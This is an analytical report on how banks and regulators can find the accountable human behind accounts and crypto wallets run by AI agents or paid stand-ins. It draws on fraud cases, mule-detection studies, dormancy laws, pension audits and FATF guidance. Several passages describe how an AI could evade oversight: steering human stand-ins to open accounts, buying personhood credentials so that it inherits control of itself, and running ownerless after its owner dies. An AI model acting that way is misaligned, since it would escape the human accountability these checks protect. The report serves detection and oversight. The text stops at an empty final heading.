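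The Chapman indictment shows the same gap between employers. Employers can check a new employee through E-Verify, a federal system that compares the employee's details with government records. The name "Lee Y." was submitted 14 times in just over 13 months, and "Jungwoo L." six times in one day. An employer that saw only its own request would have noticed nothing unusual. The system also could not compare the photograph on a driving licence with the one in the state's files. Two government agencies looked more closely and stopped all three attempts to get jobs there.

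Physical evidence came last, in October 2023, when investigators searched Chapman's home and seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each one with the name of the employer and the identity that went with it.

#### What would carry over to a hidden AI

A human directed the work in all these cases, but some of the clues would remain if an AI system had directed it. Recruiting a stand-in takes time and money, so any hidden controller has a reason to use the same person at several banks or employers. The stand-in would still know little about the work and expect a fee. If a bank ties an account to a particular phone or laptop, remote-access software would also be present, because a program in a data centre would have to work through the stand-in's device. But remote access would be unnecessary if the bank offered AI agents an approved connection.

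The two faces appeared because the man in China had to attend meetings himself. With an AI system, there would probably be only one face, because the system could have the stand-in attend every call and supply him with answers, or it could imitate the stand-in's face.

The payments would probably look different too. Chapman sent money to accounts held by named people, some with addresses in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. An AI system with no human behind it would have no one to send wages to, although it might pay for computing or hire more helpers. Its messages to the stand-in would still be evidence, but they would lead to a server, and the stand-in might sincerely describe her client as a man she had never met.

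Arnold predicts that networks of AI agents will make it less effective to disrupt evasion schemes by targeting the people in them. This seems right for the managers who coordinate the schemes, since software could take over their work. It is less convincing for stand-ins, because as long as a bank requires a human name, the scheme needs a human, and that person can be a witness.

### Why proof of personhood is not enough

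Vong was a real person, so stronger proof of that would not have helped his employer. Proof-of-personhood credentials have the same limit. These digital tokens show that the holder is human and, in most designs, that he has been issued only one. The issuer might scan his irises or meet him in person. He can then prove to a website that he is human, often without giving his name.

A credential is useful against a program that opens a thousand accounts under invented names, but a stand-in can get one honestly. If stand-ins hold credentials as often as real owners do, holding one has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't help tell the two apart. A credential that conceals the holder's name also gives the police less information than a passport would.

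People already rent out identities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities, and that he managed as many as 871 "proxy identities". According to the Chapman indictment, workers also persuaded some Americans to lend their identities for money. These deals involved names and papers, not personhood credentials, so they don't show how often people sell or rent the credentials. But someone willing to lend a passport for a fee would have little reason to refuse to lend a credential.

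An issuer can make resale harder by asking for a new scan of the face or iris at each use. This stops a buyer who has only the phone, but not a stand-in who agrees to look into the camera whenever the controller asks, much as two of the three men went to take drug tests.

The limit of one credential per person may be more valuable. If a bank accepts each credential only once, a controller who wants a hundred accounts there needs a hundred people, each of whom might talk to the police. Phagnasay received at least $3,450 for lending his identity, and paying a hundred people that much would cost about $345,000.

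### Three tests of who is in charge

A bank can tell an owner from a stand-in by checking what the person knows, what she gains and what she can change. Suppose a woman sells bicycle parts online and spends two hours a week on the business, while her AI agent orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and pays suppliers. Her account may be almost as automated as the one the student opened for a fee.

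| Test | The shop owner | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: can she explain the account's purpose and recent activity? | She can't list yesterday's payments, but she can explain why she changed suppliers in March. | She says that it is for online sales, but not what it sells. |
| Benefit: does money reach her beyond a fee? | She takes $2,000 in a good month and nothing in a bad one. | She gets $100 a month whatever the account earns. |
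| Command: does a change she asks for take effect? | She tells the agent to stop ordering brake pads, and the orders stop. | She has to ask someone else, or the change lasts only until the evening. |

#### Knowledge

The bank should ask more about purposes and decisions than about individual payments, which an accountable owner doesn't have to follow. The owner should know what the business sells and who its main suppliers are. If its spending doubled last month, she should know why, or at least how to find out.

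An honest owner can fail to answer the bank's questions because she speaks its language poorly, has a memory problem, or leaves the finances to her husband. The bank should let owners answer in their own way and bring records, but it should talk to them without the software agent, which could supply the answers.

A stand-in can also pass questioning about an account. The North Korean workers kept interview scripts in an online folder, and a controller could prepare a stand-in the same way. Follow-up questions help because a script cannot cover everything, but they would not have caught Chapman, who knew a great deal about the laptops in her house. Someone who knows about an account is involved in it, but may be a willing accomplice rather than the owner.

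#### Benefit

In the published cases, Chapman's fees came to about 1% of the money her scheme brought in, the three men's to nearly 5%, and the Wang group's to about 14%. These percentages vary too much to set a threshold, and an honest shop with thin profits might pay its owner less than 5% of its sales. How the amount is decided is more informative. Chapman charged monthly fees for her services, whereas an owner gets whatever is left after the bills and so loses out when trade is bad.

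Asking who would receive the balance if the account closed can therefore help identify the real owner. The shop owner could keep the money, while the student would probably have to send it to someone else.

An account whose money all goes to computing, online services and further accounts deserves a closer look, because nobody seems to be living on the proceeds. But many new companies spend everything they earn on growth, a founder with another job may take nothing for years, and a charity's trustees are not supposed to profit. The bank should therefore allow for the type of organisation and look at a year or more of transactions, including money the owner put in. The bank can also mistake a stand-in for a real owner if a generous commission looks like a share of the profits.

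#### Command

Being able to close an account is a poor test of command. The student can have the account closed because she is legally the bank's customer, but that gives her no power over whatever has been directing it.

The change should therefore go through the business or its software. The bank might ask the customer to lower the agent's spending limit, pause a subscription or stop payments to one supplier for a week, and then check whether the change happens and lasts. The customer should choose the details herself, so that nobody can prepare the result in advance. An owner loses little by doing this, particularly if she can pick a supplier she doesn't need that week.

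A stand-in could pass by relaying the bank's request to a hidden controller, who might carry it out to keep the account. A change that would inconvenience the controller, such as a week without outgoing transfers, is therefore more informative than a trivial one. A single success is still weak evidence, and the bank may need to repeat the request later. A real owner can fail because her software is badly designed or because she depends on a contractor who is on holiday. The bank should then find out whether she can dismiss the contractor or switch the software off, since either would show that she is still in charge despite failing.

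### How well banks detect mules

No bank can interview every customer, so it needs a way to choose which ones to interview. The best measurements come from mule detection. Ahmad and Deodhar used five years of records from Indian banks, in which investigators had confirmed some accounts as mules. Their model uses the counterparties, addresses and postal codes that an account shares with others, and how its activity changes over time. For each confirmed mule, they gave the model only records from before the day investigators flagged the account.

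The test used 14,110 accounts that the model had not seen in training, 373 of which were mules. The model flagged 337 of the mules, or 90%, and 68 of the other 13,737 accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.50%. A mule was therefore about 180 times as likely to be flagged as an account that wasn't one (the likelihood ratio). Of the accounts flagged, 83% were mules.

That last figure depends on how common mules are. They made up 2.6% of the test accounts, probably a far higher share than at most banks. At a bank with ten million accounts, 10,000 of them mules, the same model would find about 9,000 mules and wrongly flag about 49,500 other customers, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would be mules. A small team could concentrate on the accounts with the highest scores. Ahmad and Deodhar tested a simpler model, and 99 of its 100 highest-scoring alerts were mules.

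*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from live use of a new model at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. In a test on past analyst-reviewed cases, the model missed about one mule in five. Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for all customers, and their results cover one month at one bank. The model tends to flag older customers, possibly because they are more vulnerable to recruiters, so an analyst who calls one may be speaking to a victim.

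Both models learned from mules who had already been caught. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that their data labels every undetected mule as an ordinary customer, so the model learns to treat that behaviour as normal. Neither test measured how often a bank would find a stand-in for an AI system. If such a system used the student's account to move stolen money, the account might well look like a mule's. If it used the account to run an online shop, with steady sales and regular payments to suppliers, the activity would look much more like the bicycle-parts business, and a mule detector would be unlikely to flag it.

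## What it means when no human ever intervenes

An AI system that ran an online shop through the student's account could keep up steady sales and regular payments for years. The woman who sells bicycle parts would have a similar record, except that she occasionally has to step in, such as when she moves house, argues with a supplier over a damaged delivery, or notices that her agent has ordered the same tyres twice. An investigator might therefore suspect an account in which nobody ever steps in.

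People automate their accounts to avoid having to intervene, so an account may have an accountable owner even if no human ever does. How strongly the lack of intervention suggests otherwise depends on what counts as intervening and how often honest owners do it.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is an act by a person that changes or corrects how an account runs and does not result from the account's existing instructions. The bank must also be able to observe it. Examples are a changed instruction, an answer to a bank query, a disputed charge, a new address, and a response to an error such as a returned payment. Scheduled payments do not count, however many there are, because a standing order for rent goes out whether or not the tenant is alive.

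| Event in the bank's records | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|
| The rent goes out on the first of the month. | No |
| The agent switches to a cheaper supplier. | No, if its instructions already allowed this |
| Somebody logs in with the password and looks at the balance. | Unclear, because the agent may have the password |
| Somebody raises the agent's spending limit in the app. | Probably, unless the agent can change its own limit |
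| The customer telephones to dispute a duplicate charge. | Yes, if the caller is really the customer |
| The customer brings proof of a new address to a branch. | Yes |

The bank may think an account with nobody behind it has an active owner, because software that has the customer's login can do several of these things itself. It may also think an attentive owner is absent because she talks to her agent and not to her bank. If the plumber tells his agent to stop using a supplier, for example, the bank sees only that the payments end.

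### How American states decide that an owner has gone silent

American states already have rules for recognising a silent owner, because they take custody of money whose owners have lost touch with it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, set out one version in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016). It works in three steps for an ordinary bank account:

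1. The bank counts three years from the owner's last "indication of interest" in the account. Any new indication restarts the count.
2. If the account holds $50 or more and the bank has a usable address, it writes to the owner between 60 and 180 days before it reports the account to the state.
3. If the owner still does not respond, the bank reports the account and hands over the money.

An owner can indicate interest in an account by writing to the bank, telephoning (if the bank makes a record at the time), logging in, or doing anything else that reasonably shows she knows the account exists. An automatic deposit or withdrawal also counts if she authorized it in advance, but automatic reinvestment of interest or dividends does not. So if she dies and her gas bill is still paid by direct debit, the law treats the payments as indications of her interest until the money runs out.

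Illinois has the opposite rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property* does not count recurring payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most American direct deposits and bill payments, as a sign of the owner's interest. The General Assembly's *SB0062*, a 2021 bill, would have counted them, but the current statute still excludes them. The one exception is wages paid onto a payroll card, which count unless the card's issuer charges inactivity fees.

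Other states fall in between. Under the Maine Legislature's *Indication of Apparent Owner*, an automatic withdrawal that the owner authorized counts as activity, but the bank's own fees do not, so a bank cannot keep an account active by charging it. Delaware's list, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers activity that the owner directs and has no item for automatic deposits or withdrawals. A recurring transaction counts under California's law on cryptocurrency that firms hold for customers, the text of which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 822* (2025).

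| Law | Recurring payment authorized in advance | Access to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Counts | Counts |
| Illinois | Does not count if made through ACH, apart from some payroll cards | Counts |
| Maine | Withdrawals count, apart from disclosed fees | Counts |
| California, for cryptocurrency held by a firm | Counts | Counts |

The generous rules accept weak evidence that an owner is still there, which is reasonable because a state that took a living person's savings would do her a serious wrong. An investigator who wants to know whether anybody answers for an account needs the Illinois rule, and even that is not strict enough. It excludes the gas bill, but an AI agent that logs in every morning with a dead owner's password leaves a record of access that looks just like the owner's. The uniform act and the Illinois statute also presume that an agent or other representative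 acts on the owner's behalf. The drafters presumably had human representatives in mind, but if a court applied the presumption to software, each login would restart the dormancy period.

California's law has another gap. The law's three-year period usually begins when a letter or email to the owner comes back undelivered. A dead person's email account may keep accepting messages for years, in which case the period never starts.

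### Checking whether pensioners are alive

Pension payers have examined inactivity more closely because they lose money each month that they pay somebody who has died. Since 2013 the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement benefits to Americans, has looked for people aged 90 or over who have gone three years without using Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The project had identified about $165 million in payments to the dead by August 2016, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2016), and about $207 million two years later.

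The SSA usually checks by telephone whether these people are alive. The SSA Office of the Inspector General tested this method in *Effectiveness of the Social Security Administration's Medicare Non-utilization Project* (2018). The SSA had concluded that 10,608 of the 13,243 people on the 2013 list were alive, 8,853 of them after a telephone interview. The auditors narrowed this group to people who had gone another three years without using Medicare and lived within 50 miles of an audit office. They then picked 46 at random and tried to meet them.

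Of the 46 people, 35 were alive and six died during the audit. The other five (11%) had already been dead for an average of 12 years when SSA staff recorded speaking to them. The rate among everyone who passed by telephone was probably lower, because the auditors had selected people who stayed silent for longer.

One of the five died in 2004, and the SSA went on paying benefits for about 14 years. When the SSA checked, somebody gave the right name, date of birth, Social Security number, mother's maiden name and address, and knew how the benefits arrived. The auditors found an obituary online and then a death certificate. By then the SSA had overpaid about $133,000, or roughly $790 a month. The bank reported the money was still in the account, and the SSA recovered it. The auditors did not explain why somebody answered for the dead person but left the money alone.

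For 14 years, that account took in deposits that nobody should have received. Under the uniform act, each deposit would have counted as contact with the owner if the owner had authorized direct deposit, but in Illinois, deposits through the ACH network would not have counted.

The other cases show that a conversation is weak evidence that a beneficiary is alive. One woman had died in 1991, but staff noted in February 2014 that they had confirmed her details by telephone. When the auditors wrote to her in 2018, an anonymous person returned the letter with "deceased" written on it. Another beneficiary had died in 2004, but a woman claiming to be her telephoned the auditors, then was too ill to talk both times they tried to arrange an interview.

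#### Innocent reasons for silence

Most of the 35 silent people whom the auditors found alive were getting their health care outside Medicare. Nineteen used veterans' or other military health services, and seven had other insurance. Medicare had no record of their visits, just as a bank has no record of what a customer tells her agent.

Not using Medicare was even weaker evidence of death among younger pensioners. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Using Medicare Claim Data to Identify Deceased Beneficiaries Aged 80 to 89* (2024) applied the same test to people in their eighties and found 12,153 who had not used Medicare for three years. Only four matched state death reports that the SSA had rejected. In a random sample of 50, the auditors found one person who might have had two Social Security numbers, one of them marked as belonging to a dead person. They found no sign that the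 others had died, and they dropped the audit. A sample of 50 can't rule out that a few percent of the group were dead, but it shows that three years without Medicare use was a poor reason to suspect any particular person.

Few dead people still receive Social Security payments. *Social Security has dead people; very few get benefits*, a HeraldNet opinion column, describes a comparison of the SSA's files with 16.1 million California death records. The comparison found about 438,800 people whose deaths the SSA had missed, but only 245 of them, or about one in 1,800, were confirmed as dead and still being paid.

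### Software that outlives its owner

A self-funding AI agent can outlast its owner, much as a pension continues after a death when nobody tells the payer, and it might cause harm years later. Leibo and colleagues argue that society needs ways to identify an AI system, communicate with it and impose consequences on it even when it has no owner. They call this property addressability.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) develops the idea for agents that run on blockchains. The paper is speculative design, not a forecast. It explores a possible future by inventing a technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. Hu and Fangting played out the attacks and defences in it with the help of language models. But the paper starts from a real problem. An owner can die, lose the keys, or belong to an online organisation whose members drift away, and the blockchain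 records none of this, so a dead owner's wallet looks the same as that of an owner who is asleep.

Hu and Fangting expect the agent to behave as usual at first, then drift as suppliers replace the AI model it runs on and its memory fills with new material, with nobody correcting the results. They call such an agent "feralized", like a domestic animal that has gone wild. They also point out that the agent stops if its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, but anybody can restart it years later by sending it money. A bank or an exchange should therefore not assume that an inactive account has stopped for good.

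On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successor agents. This shows that people have built agents that can fund themselves, but not that any of these agents has lost its owner.

#### An invented law of inheritance

Under the fictional standard, every agent on the blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. When a register confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it in time, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

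The design then needs a reliable way to prove that an owner has died. An attacker could bribe the people who confirm deaths and take over a living owner's agents, or could suppress the news of a real death. A standard that automatically transferred valuable property when a particular person died might even give someone a reason to kill that person. Hu and Fangting respond by requiring several independent confirmations and a delay, during which the owner can cancel the transfer by proving that she is alive.

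In the last move, the agent buys proof-of-personhood credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names a wallet of its own as the heir. It then inherits control of itself, with valid documents. Hu and Fangting conclude that every improvement in the checks only moves the contest to proof of personhood. This is slightly overstated for bank accounts, because a bank can ask an heir to come to a branch and explain what she has inherited, although a hired person might still pass. But their point about false deaths applies directly to banks. If a bank gave someone else control of an account whenever the owner failed to answer its letters, a thief could gain control by stealing the owner's post.

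### How much a silent account proves

The evidential value of silence depends on how often legitimate owners intervene. The simplest model assumes that interventions arrive at random at a constant rate, so that one is equally likely in any week of the year. If an owner intervenes *r* times a year on average, the probability that she does nothing for *t* years is:

**probability of silence = e^(−r·t)**

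Suppose every legitimate owner intervenes at random, four times a year on average. The probability of two years without intervention is then e^−8, or about one in 3,000. If accounts with no accountable principal never show any intervention, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this probability, or about 3,000. On these assumptions, two years without intervention would be very strong evidence that an account has no accountable principal.

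Now suppose that one owner in ten is neglectful and intervenes only once in five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. Such an owner has an e^−0.4, or 67%, chance of being silent for two years, so silent accounts with neglectful owners make up 6.7% of all legitimate accounts. Silent accounts with other owners add only 0.03%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.067, or about 15.

| Years of silence | Ratio if every owner intervenes four times a year | Ratio if one owner in ten intervenes once in five years |
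|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 10 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 485 million | 27 |

Waiting longer helps much less than the first column suggests. When the model includes neglectful owners, even ten years of silence give a ratio of only 74. A figure like 485 million should make an investigator doubt the model, because no bank knows its customers' habits that well. The Medicare checks failed in the same way. Someone who assumed that all old people use Medicare several times a year would have taken three years without a claim as near proof of death.

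These rates are illustrative, and the true ratio is probably lower. Interventions often come in clusters, such as when somebody moves house and changes everything in a week, so real gaps are longer than the model predicts. Better agents will also leave owners less to correct. If every owner's rate fell from four interventions a year to one, 13.5% of legitimate accounts would go two years without an intervention, and the ratio would be about 7 even with no neglectful owners.

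The accounts a bank is looking for may also not be silent. A fraudster with an invented name changes his instructions often, and a stand-in's hidden controller may dispute charges like anyone else. If only 30 of every 100 accounts without an accountable principal stay silent for two years, the ratio drops from 15 to about 4.5. Silence can help find lapsed principals and companies with no principal by design, but it is little use for finding the others.

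At the bank with ten million accounts, 100 have no accountable principal. Even if all 100 were silent for two years, about 673,000 legitimate accounts would be too, so about one silent account in 6,700 would have no accountable principal.

#### Comparing an owner with her own past

A bank can do better by looking at each customer's own history. If a woman has intervened about once a month for six years, then under a constant-rate model the probability of a year without any intervention is e^−12, or about one in 163,000. If such a year occurs, either something has changed or her rate was never constant. She may be dead or ill, or she may have bought an AI agent to handle her bills.

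It also helps to count the times the owner should have reacted. Suppose an account has had five obvious errors, such as double charges, and an attentive owner has a 60% chance of responding to each. The chance that she ignores all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%. The bank learns much less from a year in which nothing went wrong, since she had no reason to call. But neglectful owners also ignore errors, so the bank still has to find out whether anyone would respond if asked.

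### Asking for a human response

A human challenge is a request that a responsible person should be able to meet and software alone should not. It is a stronger test than waiting to see whether a human intervenes, because it gives the owner a reason to respond. A man who has not touched his account for four years may still answer a letter from his bank within a week.

#### When to send a challenge

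A challenge takes up the customer's time, so the bank should first do the checks that require nothing from her. The SSA's auditors found three of the five dead pensioners through online searches. A match with a death record still needs confirmation, because two people can share a name and officials make mistakes. Under the uniform act, a life insurer's match with the federal death file does not by itself prove a claim, and the insurer has up to 90 days to confirm the death unless other state rules set the time.

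If the records show no human intervention, the best candidates for a challenge are accounts where software moves money and the owner has not responded to events that called for a response. The bank can also send a challenge when a delegation credential expires. It could challenge a small random sample of other accounts each year, so that a controller cannot learn which behaviour avoids a challenge.

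An account that passes a check should be checked again later. The SSA left anyone it had found alive out of later reviews, so an impostor who passed once could have kept collecting benefits until someone else noticed. The auditors recommended repeat interviews, and the SSA agreed.

#### Which channel to use

The challenge has to reach the owner through a channel that the software does not control. An agent that manages a customer's email can read a message from her bank and answer it, so a reply does not prove that she saw it. The bank should use a postal address or telephone number that it held before the software began to operate the account, as it should when it suspects a takeover.

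A letter also helps because relatives or neighbours may open it. The anonymous person who returned the auditors' letter revealed a death that the telephone interview had missed. But the person who opens the post may be the one taking the money. The Social Security Administration accepts an interview with a "representative payee", who manages someone else's benefits, as confirmation that the beneficiary is alive. Most payees are presumably honest, but one who was keeping a dead beneficiary's money would have the strongest reason to lie.

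Questions about personal details, such as a mother's maiden name, are a weak test because the people who answered for the dead pensioners knew them. It is better to ask the customer to explain a decision or change how the account runs, as a bank would when it suspects a stand-in. For an account with a lot at stake, the customer should appear in person. The auditors wanted face-to-face interviews for everyone on the SSA's list, but the SSA refused, saying that people over 90 may be unable to reach an office and that home visits could endanger its staff. A bank would have to offer alternatives, such as a visit to a local notary.

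#### How long to wait

Existing practice gives people weeks or months to respond. The SSA sends an appointment letter, tries twice more if the person misses the appointment, then gives a final warning before suspending payments. California requires firms to send notice by certified mail between six and twelve months before they must report a customer's cryptocurrency. The uniform act's procedure for shares suits a bank well. If a firm does not normally write to the owner by post, it sends an email, then promptly tries a letter if it gets no reply within 30 days.

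Sixty to ninety days of trying to reach the owner through at least two channels seems reasonable when little money is moving. If large sums are leaving the account, the bank cannot wait that long and may have to limit payments while it tries to reach the owner. It can act sooner if the measure is easy to reverse. The SSA suspends the benefits of people it cannot find, but according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up* (2019), it takes the next step only after at least seven continuous years of suspension.

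#### What a failure costs an honest customer

The SSA also writes to pensioners abroad every year or two to check that they exist, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Non-responders to the Social Security Administration's Foreign Enforcement Questionnaires* (2017). Kiplinger's *Social Security Payments Were Suspended for Some Americans Abroad* reports that some living pensioners who did not reply lost their benefits until they completed the form. A temporary suspension can mean unpaid rent for someone who lives on a pension, and a shop owner whose account stopped for a month might lose her suppliers.

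The people most likely to miss a challenge are in hospital, travelling, recently moved, or unable to read the letter. Sending several letters helps less than one might expect, because a single cause can make someone miss them all. If an honest customer has an independent 30% chance of missing each of three letters, she misses all three only 2.7% of the time. But a customer who spends those three months in hospital misses every one.

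Suppose the bank challenges the 673,000 silent customers and 2% of them fail, along with 95 of the 100 accounts without an accountable principal. About 13,500 honest customers would fail, or roughly 140 for each true case. If a fifth of the silent customers ignored the letters, about 135,000 would fail. That rate is plausible because the group includes nearly all the neglectful owners. A bank should treat a failure as a reason to look further, and keep essential payments such as rent and wages going while it investigates. It should never hand control to another person because the owner did not answer.

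#### Voice and video imitation

The impostors who deceived the SSA were apparently human and needed only a telephone and some personal details. With AI, software could attempt the same deception without recruiting anyone, by imitating a customer's voice or face to answer a remote challenge. North Korean job applicants have disguised their faces, and financial firms have reported suspected deepfakes. These cases show that people attempt such imitation, but not how often it gets past a bank.

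The effect on the evidence is lopsided. Let 2% of honest owners fail a challenge, and let the share of accounts without an accountable principal that pass it vary:

| Accounts without a principal that pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.92 |

When imitation rarely works, passing a remote challenge cuts the odds that nobody answers for the account to about a twentieth of what they were. When imitation works half the time, a pass only halves those odds, but a failure is still fairly strong evidence that nobody answers for the account. Remote challenges can therefore help pick out accounts for a closer look even when a pass is no longer a good reason to clear one.

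If the bank calls the customer unannounced on a number it has held for years, an impostor must also control the customer's telephone, so this check is harder to defeat than an incoming call. For the most important accounts, the bank or somebody it trusts needs to meet the customer. The meeting proves only that a living person came, so the bank must still check whether the account is really hers to run.

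## Finding who controls a wallet or program with no named customer

A bank can ask a customer to come to a branch because it has that customer's details on file. With cryptocurrency, people and software can hold money without being anyone's customer.

A self-custodied wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet whose user holds the keys and can move the money without a bank or exchange. Anyone can make as many of these wallets as they like by generating pairs of keys on a computer, without giving a name. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pays it out under fixed rules when someone triggers it. Nobody can change the program once it is on the blockchain unless its developers built in a way to do so.

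Customer due diligence starts when somebody applies for an account, because the bank can refuse to open one until it has the applicant's name. Nobody has to apply for a self-custodied wallet or for permission to publish a smart contract, so no firm has a file on either. The investigator must use the public record of amounts and addresses to work back from what the wallet or program does to whoever directs it.

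### FATF's three classes

Regulators already face this problem in decentralised finance, or DeFi, which offers trading, lending and other financial services through smart contracts. Users had about $86.6 billion in DeFi in May 2026, 85% more than three years earlier, according to FATF's non-binding guidance, *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (July 2026).

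FATF's standards apply to people and organisations, not to software such as smart contracts. Anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service may therefore have to register and check customers as other financial firms do. FATF divides these services into three classes.

| Class | Example | How the standards apply |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable controllers | A known company can replace the code. | They apply, and the authorities should license or register the controllers. |
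| Controllers who cannot readily be identified | Somebody keeps changing the fees, but only under a pseudonym. | They apply in principle. If the authorities cannot enforce them, they treat the service like one with no controller and keep looking. |
| No controller | Nobody can change the code or decide how it operates. | They do not apply, so the authorities rely on regulated firms that deal with the service. |

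A service with a hidden controller can look just like one with no controller. To tell them apart, an investigator can look for something that only a controller could have done. If the code was changed with a key last month, somebody or something holds that key, and the investigator has a reason to keep searching. If the developers permanently gave up the power to change the code, looking for who holds that power won't help, although somebody may still influence the service by other means.

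### The signs of control

FATF defines control as the ability to make key decisions. These include changing or stopping the code, spending shared funds, choosing who may take part, and appointing the people who do these things. A person who makes a significant profit from the service may also count as a controller, but someone who has no influence and only owns a token that has gone up in price does not.

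FATF then lists twelve indicators, seven on the blockchain and five off it, as a guide rather than a fixed test. The table groups them by what an investigator would look for.

| Indicator | Why it suggests control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power to upgrade or pause the code | The holder can replace the rules or stop the service. | A publicly disclosed emergency switch may exist only for security. |
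| Power over settings and outside data | Somebody who sets fees or overrides a price feed can change results without touching the code. | The code may allow only small changes. |
| Voting tokens | A few holders may be able to decide every vote. | The votes may cover only minor matters. |
| Profits | Fees regularly go to the same addresses. | The recipients may have no say in the service. |
| Website or app | Its operator decides how most people reach the service. | Users may be able to reach the code without the website. |
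| Companies, developers and branding | They may hold the keys, employ the main contributors or set the plans. | A developer can contribute code without having control. |

A service can have thousands of voters and still be under one person's control. Many DeFi services have a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which people who hold a particular token vote on changes. Suppose 10,000 wallets hold such tokens, and the founder has 30% of the tokens, spread over 40 of those wallets. If the holders of only a fifth of the other tokens vote, the founder has 30% against their 14% and wins every time. An investigator who counted wallets would see 10,000 participants. FATF therefore advises supervisors to look for wallets that behave alike, and for small holders who have delegated their votes to a large one.

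Control of a DAO can also change quickly. Attackers have sometimes used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to gain a majority of votes and pass a proposal that let them steal the funds. A finding about who controls a DAO should therefore be dated.

FATF warns supervisors not to rely on a service's own claim to be decentralised. The developer of a token called SafeMoon told investors that the money supporting trade in it was locked away, but he and two others had secretly kept tokens that let them withdraw that money. They made over $7 million. Investors who knew where to look could have tested the claim by checking who held those tokens.

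FATF's indicators are broader than the definition of an accountable principal, because FATF wants to find somebody who can carry out financial-crime checks. A website's operator may be easy to find but unable to stop the smart contract behind the site. FATF also counts companies and foundations as "persons", so an investigator who finds that a company is in control still has to look for the people who run it.

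### How few countries apply the standard

An investigator can rarely look up the controller in a regulator's files. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi, four had introduced licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered a DeFi service. 132 had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that fell within FATF's standards.

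In the press statement issued with the report, FATF (2026) describes the last figure differently, saying that 132 of 143 jurisdictions, or almost 93%, have not implemented the standards for DeFi. But 132 is almost 93% of 142, not of 143, and failing to find a service is different from failing to implement a standard. The report's version is probably right.

Some of the 132 jurisdictions may have no such service to find, because the 20 largest DeFi services hold more than 70% of the money. But only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risks, so at least 106 of the 132 reported finding none without having done an assessment.

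A regulator can learn who controls a service by licensing it. DerivaDex, the only DeFi service operating from Bermuda, applied for a licence there that limits it to 1,000 active users. The regulator knows who governs the service, and an outside firm checks its users' identities.

### Applying the indicators to an AI agent

FATF wrote its indicators for financial services, but an investigator can ask much the same questions about an AI agent that holds its own keys. Some agents generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. Not even the person who launched the agent can then extract the keys or sign in its place. But people launch these agents to make money, and as Hu and Fangting point out, the person who launches one usually keeps separate owner keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus.

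A hypothetical agent sells weather forecasts to other programs. It earns $12,000 a month in a stablecoin, pays $4,000 for computing, sends $7,500 to one address and keeps $500. No human approves or signs any of these payments.

#### Who can change its instructions

The investigator should find out whether anyone can replace the agent's code, edit its instructions or change the AI model it uses. Past changes are the best evidence, because somebody must have had the power to make them.

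*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose state can change only as programs on a blockchain allow. It reports that on 2 August 2026 the developer irreversibly gave up the right to change those programs, so neither the developer nor the operator of the host computer can now rewrite them. However, an operator who holds the agent's key can still act as the agent, and harmful information in a valid form can still influence it. The blockchain's record shows that the right key signed each step, but it doesn't identify a human operator.

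The weather agent could have the same weakness. A person who supplies all its weather data has some influence over what it sells, even if they can't change its code. FATF's indicator on control of outside data covers this kind of influence.

#### Who pays for its computing

The $4,000 a month goes to whoever runs the agent's machines. If that is an ordinary cloud company, it probably has a customer's name, email address and payment card. The first bill is especially useful because a new agent has no earnings, so somebody else must have paid the bill or put money in the wallet. By the second year the agent may pay for everything itself, so recent payments would lead only to its own wallet.

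Some decentralised networks sell computing through smart contracts and may have no customer records. In that case, an investigator can trace the first transfer into the agent's wallet. That transfer might have come from an exchange that has a record of who its customer is.

#### Who can switch off its host

A wallet automates an agent's payments by letting it pay without a person's approval, but an operator can still shut down the server or AI model the agent depends on. Developers of wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call a misconception in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two fields. Sealing the keys stops people from reading or using them, but it doesn't stop an operator from turning off the machine.

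The company that owns the server can stop the agent but may not be its principal, because it may not know that the agent exists among the thousands of programs on its machines. The investigator needs to find a customer who knows about the agent and can tell the company to turn it off. If the agent runs in several places, that customer must be able to stop every copy.

Servers can also provide evidence. Samourai Wallet was a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. Its server was in Iceland, and authorities there obtained transaction data from it that FATF calls critical to the American case against the two founders. They received prison sentences of five and four years.

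#### Where the surplus goes

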